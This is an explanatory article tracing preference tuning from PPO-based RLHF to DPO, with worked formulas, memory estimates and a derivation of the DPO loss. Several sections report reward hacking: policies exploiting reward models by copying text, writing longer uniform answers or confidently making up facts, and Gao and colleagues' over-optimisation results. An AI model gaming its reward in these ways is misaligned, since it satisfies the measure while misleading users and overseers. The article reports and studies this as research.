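# From PPO-based RLHF to DPO, IPO and KTO, and who can now tune models on preferences

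## What is preference tuning, and how was it done before 2023?

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which responses are better. Usually a person, but sometimes another model, compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes answers like it more probable. In *Life after DPO*, a lecture at Stanford, Lambert (2024) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama 2 among the models that depend on preference tuning. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same process can be applied to image and speech generators.

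Until 2023, the standard method of preference tuning was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first trained a model on example answers, then trained a second network on human preferences to score responses, and finally used reinforcement learning to push the first model towards high scores. In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues) introduced DPO, which replaced the scoring network and reinforcement learning with a single loss on a fixed dataset. DPO and its successors IPO and KTO made preference tuning much simpler to run. DPO still uses RLHF's preference data, its model of human choice and its penalty for drifting from the starting model.

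### Why compare answers at all?

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to be useful. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because many web pages do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes this as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks.

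The obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. This works up to a point, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives reasons why imitation falls short. The training objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also rewards the model for reproducing weak examples as well as strong ones.

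People also have to write the examples, which they can't do for some tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that a person could recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. The problem is milder with text, but Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are still often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, most people can pick the better of two summaries faster than they can write a good one.

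Labellers usually compared responses rather than scoring them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments people found it hard to give consistent numerical scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful. Comparisons are noisy too, and the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

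### One prompt through three stages

Stiennon and colleagues print a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who is nervous about his first ever date and wants tips on what to bring and what to do. The next day, he and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach. The model must summarise this post, $x$, in fewer than 48 tokens.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, the model trains on Reddit posts paired with their authors' own summaries. It can then produce a passable summary of the beach post. Developers keep a frozen copy of this model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and continue training another copy, the policy $\pi$. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term that here means the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

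**The reward model.** Suppose a labeller compares two summaries of the post. The shorter one says the poster has a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. The fuller one adds that this is his first ever date, that he is going by bicycle and that he is nervous. If the labeller prefers the fuller summary, it becomes the chosen response $y_w$ and the shorter one becomes the rejected response $y_l$. Together they form a preference pair.

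A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build it from the SFT model, putting a layer that outputs one number in place of the layer that predicts tokens. Nobody supplies the correct scores. The only data are the pairs, so training needs an assumption that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

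$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the fuller summary scores 1.5 and the shorter one 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the fuller one is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it. This is why Stiennon and colleagues shift their finished reward model's scores so that those for human-written summaries average zero.

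The reward model's loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the choices that people actually made, averaged over the dataset $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss for the beach pair is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, it would be 1.31. Minimising the loss therefore raises the score of the response the labeller preferred relative to the other, and the effect is strongest for pairs that the reward model currently ranks in the wrong order.

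As the gap between two scores grows, the Bradley-Terry formula moves the probability that a person will choose the lower-scored option towards zero. This is not quite realistic, because people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. The formula still works reasonably well. In a cross-validation test, Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72% of the time and those of other labellers 70% of the time. These figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

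**Reinforcement learning.** The last stage needs prompts but no new labels. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in most early work proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

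Without the reward term, the optimal policy would be identical to the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. In practice, developers subtract $\beta$ times the log-ratio from each response's score. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write the fuller beach summary, the log-ratio is $\ln 20$, or about 3, so the penalty is about 0.3 and a score of 1.5 falls to 1.2.

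The KL penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a narrow range of text, and its scores can mean very little outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of policies against an early version of their reward model with different values of $\beta$, then having labellers compare the output with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy that put all its probability on one high-scoring answer would move far from the reference model. In their experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge style alone and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

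The penalty does not correct a reward model that has learned the wrong thing from its labellers. Ziegler and colleagues call their trained summarisers "smart copiers" because the models copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. The team suspects that some labellers checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, which would have taught the reward model to favour copying.

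### Offline and online training

In offline training, the policy learns from a fixed dataset of responses. Every pass over the data presents the same two summaries of the beach post, even if the policy would now write different ones. In online training, the current policy writes new summaries of the beach post, something scores or ranks them, and the policy updates before writing more. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. In its experiments, both kinds of training use the same loss and differ only in where the responses come from. Responses written by the model in training, or by a very recent copy of it, are called on-policy data.

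By this definition, the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is online, even though a reward model replaces the human labeller while it runs.

The older papers use "online" and "offline" differently, to describe how people collect labels. For Ziegler and colleagues, "online" meant sending the policy's latest samples to labellers during training and refitting the reward model to their answers. This helped with Reddit summaries, where labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on labelled samples from the original model. It made no clear difference for the style tasks. Stiennon and colleagues moved to what they called the "offline setting", meaning that they collected labels in large batches, but their policy still trained on its own fresh samples.

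### From Atari to InstructGPT

Before the recipe was used on language models, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, even though it was unclear how to write a reward function for that by hand. The researchers used reinforcement learning algorithms other than PPO, and had no language model to stay close to.

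Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and added PPO and the KL penalty. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to continue stories in a more positive tone or with more physical description, and people preferred the results to the untuned model's about 86% of the time. For summarization, they used 60,000 labels, and the model learned to copy text from the source.

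Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization with larger models and supervised their labellers much more closely. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised training. The tuned models wrote longer summaries, and controlling for length reduced their advantage over the human-written ones by about five points.

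InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might type. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for another 33,000. They ranked four to nine outputs at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts without labels. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a result that drew attention. In their judgment, a modest labelling project had improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in model size.

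That comparison overstates the effect of preference tuning, since InstructGPT had also had supervised fine-tuning and GPT-3 had not. The fairer baseline is a 175-billion-parameter model that stopped after supervised fine-tuning, and InstructGPT beat it about 73% of the time. So the reward model and reinforcement learning added a good deal to supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues say the model learned mostly the preferences of their labellers and researchers, although a separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, liked the results about as much.

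### Open models in early 2023

Anyone who wanted to reproduce this outside a large company needed an open model, one whose weights they could download and train further. Several groups had one by the spring of 2023, and Lambert's lecture lists what they did with it. Stanford's Alpaca, in March, was Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models. Vicuna, later that month, was trained on conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and shared online. Koala, in early April, used a mixture of such sources. Dolly, from the company Databricks, followed with 15,000 examples written by people. Each model learned mainly by imitation, often of a model that had itself been through RLHF.

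One exception was StableVicuna, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and PPO, all on public datasets. Lambert calls it ahead of its time. In *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject, he recalls that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to get an open version of RLHF working, and that most models described as "aligned" had only had supervised fine-tuning.

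A lack of preference data cannot be the whole explanation. Stiennon and colleagues released more than 64,000 comparisons in 2020, Anthropic also made its preference data public, and in April 2023 the volunteer project OpenAssistant published a corpus of conversations with over 460,000 quality ratings.

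## Why was PPO-based RLHF hard to run?

Groups that had an open model and a preference dataset still had to get the reinforcement learning stage to work. PPO needs several large networks running at the same time, and its many settings affect one another. The reward score can also rise steadily while the answers get worse.

### One PPO step

John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), years before it was used to train chatbots. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), PPO came to dominate early large-scale RLHF because it could use a learned reward while limiting how far the policy drifted. The settings quoted below come from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), in which Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues publicly reproduced OpenAI's summarisation experiments using Pythia models of up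 to 6.9 billion parameters.

In each round of training, the policy responds to 512 prompts, the beach post perhaps among them. The program charges the KL penalty token by token and adds the reward model's score at the last token. If $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it and $T$ is the last position, the reward for that token is

$$R_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

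Adding up $R_t$ over the fuller beach summary gives its penalised score, which was 1.2 in the earlier example.

That total gives no indication of which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains another network, the value network, to predict from the prompt and the tokens so far how much reward is still to come. Call its prediction just before token $t$ $V_t$. If the prediction is 0.9 before the policy writes "nervous" and 1.2 afterwards, the word seems to have improved the summary's prospects by 0.3. In general, the change is $\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$, and the advantage of a token combines its own change with those that follow:

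$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

A positive advantage means that things went better than the value network expected. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate relies entirely on the network's next prediction, and is wrong whenever the network is. With $\lambda = 1$, the predictions in the middle cancel and the estimate becomes the reward the policy actually received minus $V_t$. This removes the network's bias, but it is noisy, because the credit for "nervous" now depends on every word the policy happened to write after it. Huang and colleagues use 0.95. (The full formula also discounts later rewards, but they switch this off.)

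The policy then updates to maximise the clipped objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is an average over the tokens in the batch. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it generated the batch, so the ratio $\rho_t$ starts at 1 and changes as the weights change. The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit, and $\epsilon$ is usually small, such as 0.2.

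Suppose the policy gave "nervous" a probability of 0.10 when it wrote the summary, and the word has a positive advantage. Raising the probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, where the clipped term becomes flat. If the advantage were negative, lowering the probability would improve the objective only until it reached 0.08. The minimum matters when the probability has moved the wrong way. If updates for other tokens have lowered the probability of a word with a positive advantage from 0.10 to 0.05, the clipped term alone would be flat and would not correct the change. The minimum selects the unclipped term instead, which still pushes the probability back up.

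Clipping discourages large changes from the version of the policy that generated the current samples. Hundreds of small clipped steps can still take the policy far from where it started, so the KL penalty separately penalizes its distance from the reference model.

The value network trains on the same batch to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. After four passes, the program discards the batch and the updated policy generates a new one. Huang and colleagues repeat this for about 1,950 rounds, until the policy has generated a million summaries. Their reward model trained for only one pass over 92,858 preference pairs.

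### Four networks and a text generator

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) name the need to coordinate four models as one reason PPO is hard to scale up. These models take a lot of memory, especially the ones being trained. A parameter in training takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes, for its weight. For a network of 7 billion parameters, its parameters therefore take about 112 GB in training, or 14 GB if frozen.

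| Network | Status | Bytes per parameter | Memory at 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | trained | 16 | 112 GB |
| Value network | trained | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reward model | frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reference model | frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | | 252 GB |

This total leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores while it computes. The data-centre GPUs of the time, Nvidia's A100 and H100, typically had 80 GB each, so four could barely hold the networks. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model would take 112 GB by the same count. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* gives a lower estimate of 10 bytes per trained parameter, which leaves out gradients and the precise copy of the weights. The four networks would still need 168 GB by that estimate.

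In practice, the memory isn't fully divided among GPUs. Huang and colleagues used machines with eight H100s and a common memory-saving scheme, ZeRO stage 2, which splits gradients and optimiser data between the GPUs but keeps a full copy of the weights on each. At 7 billion parameters, each GPU would hold 56 GB of weights plus an eighth of the remaining 196 GB, or about 80 GB in all, which leaves no room for activations. This is probably why, for their 6.9-billion-parameter runs, they moved the reference and reward models into the machine's ordinary memory, which is slower to access.

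The generation loop also takes time. A network can score a finished 53-token summary in one pass, but writing it takes a pass for every token, because each depends on the one before. Huang and colleagues' policies always generated 53 tokens per prompt, so a full run of a million summaries produced 53 million tokens. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't require generating text, PPO has to alternate between generating and training, with the weights changing each time.

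### Noisy gradients and fragile settings

In PPO's original uses, such as controlling a simulated robot, the choice at each step was fairly small. A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and the reward model scores the response only when it is complete. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, gives the number of possible actions and the sparse feedback as reasons why learning the policy is harder in RLHF than in related problems.

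Rafailov and colleagues offer a more specific diagnosis in the DPO paper. Suppose every plausible answer to one prompt scores around 5, and every plausible answer to another scores around −5. An update based on raw scores would push up all the sampled answers to the first prompt, including the poor ones, and push down all the answers to the second. These pushes cancel out over enough samples, but in any one batch they are mostly noise. The remedy is to subtract a baseline for each prompt. In Rafailov and colleagues' analysis, the appropriate baseline is

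$$\beta \log \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

which depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it leaves the best policy unchanged. Nobody can compute it, though, because the sum runs over every possible response. A value network can learn to approximate it, but that network can be hard to train too. Some earlier work used the score of one human-written answer instead, which amounts to estimating the whole sum from a single sample. The argument is theoretical, and it comes from researchers who were proposing a replacement for PPO. Zheng and colleagues' experiments give it some indirect support, since training the value network before letting the policy move made their runs more stable.

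In 2023, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance studied which parts of PPO matter for language models, working mainly with a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. With a plain version of PPO, the training loss stabilized and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers better. The policy had learned to produce patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Its answers became longer and more uniform, and it drifted far from the reference model. The researchers recommended monitoring response length, KL divergence and perplexity (a measure of how unsure the model is about its own text), because reward and loss can both look fine when training is failing.

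They then changed one component at a time:

- Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation made no visible difference.
- Normalising rewards and cutting off extreme values steadied training for a while, and so did doing the same to advantages. In longer runs, some of these settings showed the same drift.
- A KL penalty at every token, with a coefficient of 0.05, kept training stable for much longer. Anthropic had earlier used 0.001 and seen little effect.
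- A bonus for varied output could also work, but it was very sensitive to its settings and to how they coded it, and it had no clear advantage over the KL penalty.
- Starting the value network from the reward model or from the SFT model led to similar results.
- Starting the policy from a model without supervised fine-tuning failed, and badly damaged its language ability.

They combined the choices that worked into a recipe called PPO-max, which stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts testing for harmful answers, human judges preferred the PPO-max model's output 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5% of the time, with ties making up the rest. On prompts testing helpfulness, the gap was smaller, at 44% to 30%. The comparisons of individual choices are less reliable than this final result, because the team ran most of them on a subset of the Chinese data, stopped when they had seen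 enough, and were looking for stability more than for the best possible answers.

Huang and colleagues list 25 details of the code, several of which can spoil a run without producing an error message. One is dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability each time the policy computes it, so $\rho_t$ differs from 1 before the policy has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable too. Another is the common practice of using the end-of-text token as filler to make sequences equal in length. Training ignores filler, so it also ignores the real end marker, and the model may never learn to stop.

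The reward model also depends on the end marker, because it is trained to produce a meaningful score only at that token. A summary that reaches the length limit without an end marker has no meaningful score, so Huang and colleagues gave it −1. They inferred this fix partly from the behaviour of OpenAI's released model and partly from older code.

"The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" used a single learning rate and trained every model size with four random seeds. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the summaries of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The judge tended to favour longer summaries, and the PPO models wrote longer ones than the SFT models, but the PPO models also won when summaries of similar length were compared. So PPO does work on open models if the details are implemented correctly.

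However, the details don't always carry over from one project to another. Zheng and colleagues recommend normalising rewards, but a related step in Huang and colleagues' code led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate, and made little difference when summaries were the same length. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which presents a toolkit for testing preference-tuning methods with simulated feedback, reports that the usual way of normalising advantages, separately for each small group of samples, made training unstable, so the toolkit normalises them over the whole batch instead. The KL coefficient it settled on also differed between two versions of the same task, at 0.02 for human preferences and 0.002 for simulated ones.

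Huang and colleagues list 14 settings for PPO, not counting those for the reward model, and five for DPO. Each attempt at PPO needed a machine with eight GPUs, so a group without much computing power could not try many combinations of settings.

### Over-optimising the reward model

Good code doesn't help if the reward model is wrong. Among the pairs on which Zheng and colleagues' English reward model disagreed most with people was one where a user asks for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. In one answer, the assistant asks for more information about the dish. In the other, it confidently describes kleicha as a porridge, and the reward model scored this answer higher. A policy trained on such scores would learn to make up answers rather than ask for information.

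Stiennon and colleagues had already found that heavy optimisation could make a reward model's scores negatively correlated with human preference. Measuring this effect precisely with human judges would have taken a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and used those pairs to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran PPO against a proxy, with no KL penalty, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

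The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. (Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The score returns to its starting value at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far out. If the formula holds that far, a policy that moves 2.7 times the ideal distance loses everything it gained from reinforcement learning, even though its measured reward is higher than ever.

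Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they could withstand more optimisation. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the proxies substantially, whereas making four passes over the same data gave no improvement. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one but did not exploit the proxy any more.

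Reinforcement learning was not the cause, because Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they sampled many responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits the offline losses that came later, so doing without a separate reward model does not remove the problem.

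Zheng and colleagues found the KL penalty critical. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may depend on their settings. The two findings are fairly compatible, because an experimenter with a gold score can stop training at the peak and has little use for a penalty. Developers tuning a real model have no gold score, so a penalty that limits how far the policy moves is useful to them.

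The experiment probably understates how bad the problem is in practice. The gold model only approximates what people want, and its labels were perfectly consistent, unlike those of human labellers. It also has the same architecture as the proxies, so it may make some of the same errors.

Huang and colleagues trained four 1-billion-parameter policies that differed only in the random seed. Two drifted very far from the reference model, reaching KL divergences of around 50 and 85. Both scored higher than the other two on the full training objective, which includes the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the two policies had begun running words together without spaces.

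### The open attempts of 2023

The early open projects mostly addressed the engineering. CarperAI's trlX, which Havrilla and colleagues described in a 2023 conference paper, was a library for running RLHF at large scale. Microsoft's DeepSpeed team built a pipeline that reproduced all three stages of InstructGPT's training. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) claims that the pipeline could train models with hundreds of billions of parameters at a fraction of the usual cost, and that no accessible and efficient alternative existed. Both projects saved other groups from writing the generation loop and memory management themselves, but users still had no way to tell from these tools whether a rising reward reflected a real improvement in the model.

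In April 2023, Hugging Face tried to make RLHF more affordable with StackLLaMA. It took preferences from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by treating the higher-voted answer as the preferred one, so it didn't have to pay labellers. To save memory, it froze the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in a compressed form that takes 7 GB and trained only small added layers, known as adapters. The policy and the reference model shared the frozen part, which removed one of the four networks. Users still had to train a reward model, choose PPO's settings and run it.

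When Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on dialogue, they wanted to compare it with an existing PPO model. They chose one from trlX's public examples that had been trained on Anthropic's preference data and, judging by its name, was a 6-billion-parameter Pythia model. They found no prompt or sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is) that made it better than base Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model with no preference tuning. They dropped it and used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO.

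This is better evidence about the state of public implementations than about PPO itself. Rafailov and colleagues trained their own PPO model with trlX, and its Reddit summaries beat the human-written ones 57% of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 61% for DPO. The algorithm and the library could clearly produce a decent model. Huang and colleagues later got strong summaries from PPO with the same Pythia family, so the base models were not the obstacle either, at least for summarisation.

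Lambert took a similar view in late 2023, writing in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* that some PPO models were solid but that nobody knew the method's true limits because it was so tricky to work with. He quoted Starling's developers, who had found PPO's hyperparameters difficult to tune for their open 7-billion-parameter model but got strong results from online reinforcement learning once they had the right ones. It took controlled experiments to show how PPO compares with DPO when PPO is well tuned.

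A method that only experts could get to work was not much use to a small group in 2023, though. Huang and colleagues describe their work as the first open reproduction of the way OpenAI's summarisation results improved with model size. Their paper appeared in March 2024, three and a half years after OpenAI's and ten months after DPO.

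## How does DPO do without a reward model and reinforcement learning?

PPO searches for a good policy by trial and error. DPO skips this search because the KL-penalised objective of RLHF has an exact solution that can be written as a single formula. The formula contains a sum over every possible response, which is too large to compute, but Rafailov and colleagues showed that the sum cancels when the solution is substituted into the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting loss depends only on the recorded preference pairs, the policy and the reference model.

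### The derivation in four steps

The first step finds the best policy for a given reward function $r$. For one prompt, RLHF maximises the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ puts everything into one logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{g(x,y)}\right], \qquad g(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

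This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't, because its values over all responses don't add up to 1. They add up to

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing the denominator by $Z(x)$ makes it a proper distribution, and changes the objective only by $\log Z(x)$, which the policy can't affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

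$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model could write only the two beach summaries, and wrote each half the time. The fuller one scores 1.5 and the shorter one 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes the fuller summary 73% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so the policy follows the scores more closely. It writes the fuller summary 88% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

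Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier work with this formula. Nobody can use it directly, because it contains $\beta \log Z(x)$, the same baseline that would have made PPO's updates less noisy but can't be computed. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ possible summaries of 53 tokens.

The second step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

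$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A response's score is therefore $\beta$ times its log-ratio under the best policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both scores contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels:

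$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The chance that a person prefers one response to another now depends only on probabilities that the two models can compute. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives the summaries probabilities of 88% and 12%. Their log-ratios are about 0.57 and −1.43, which differ by 2. Multiplying this difference by $\beta$ gives 1, the original difference between the scores.

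The last step turns this into a training method. Nobody knows the true reward or its best policy, but the dataset records what people chose. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

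Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ stands for $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. The formula is the reward model's loss with this quantity in place of $r$. DPO therefore does learn a reward model, but the scores come from the policy itself, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Lambert remarks in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that people often miss this point.

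The same substitution works for rankings of more than two responses, such as those InstructGPT's labellers produced. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: a person picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. The prompt-only term cancels out of the probability of each choice. Lambert says developers use this version far less than the pairwise one.

DPO also handles the KL penalty differently. PPO penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model on text the policy has just generated, and some PPO implementations adjust $\beta$ during training. DPO never measures the KL divergence during training. Developers choose $\beta$ in advance, and $\beta$ and the dataset together determine which policy minimises the loss.

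### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that, under certain assumptions, DPO can represent any preferences that an ordinary reward model can. This holds even though DPO considers only scores that equal $\beta$ times a log-ratio, while an ordinary reward model can output any number.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same choices and have the same best policy. They show in Theorem 1 that every reward function has an equivalent of the form $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, for some policy $\pi$.

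The proof is to subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward function. The result is equivalent to the original because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. By the rearranged formula above, the result equals $\beta$ times a log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each group of equivalent rewards contains only one function of this form. If there were two, their policies' probabilities would differ by a factor that depends only on the prompt. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the factor must be 1.

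The theorem explicitly assumes that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. It also implicitly assumes, in the phrase "some policy", that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. But a real network has a limited number of weights, and changing them to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

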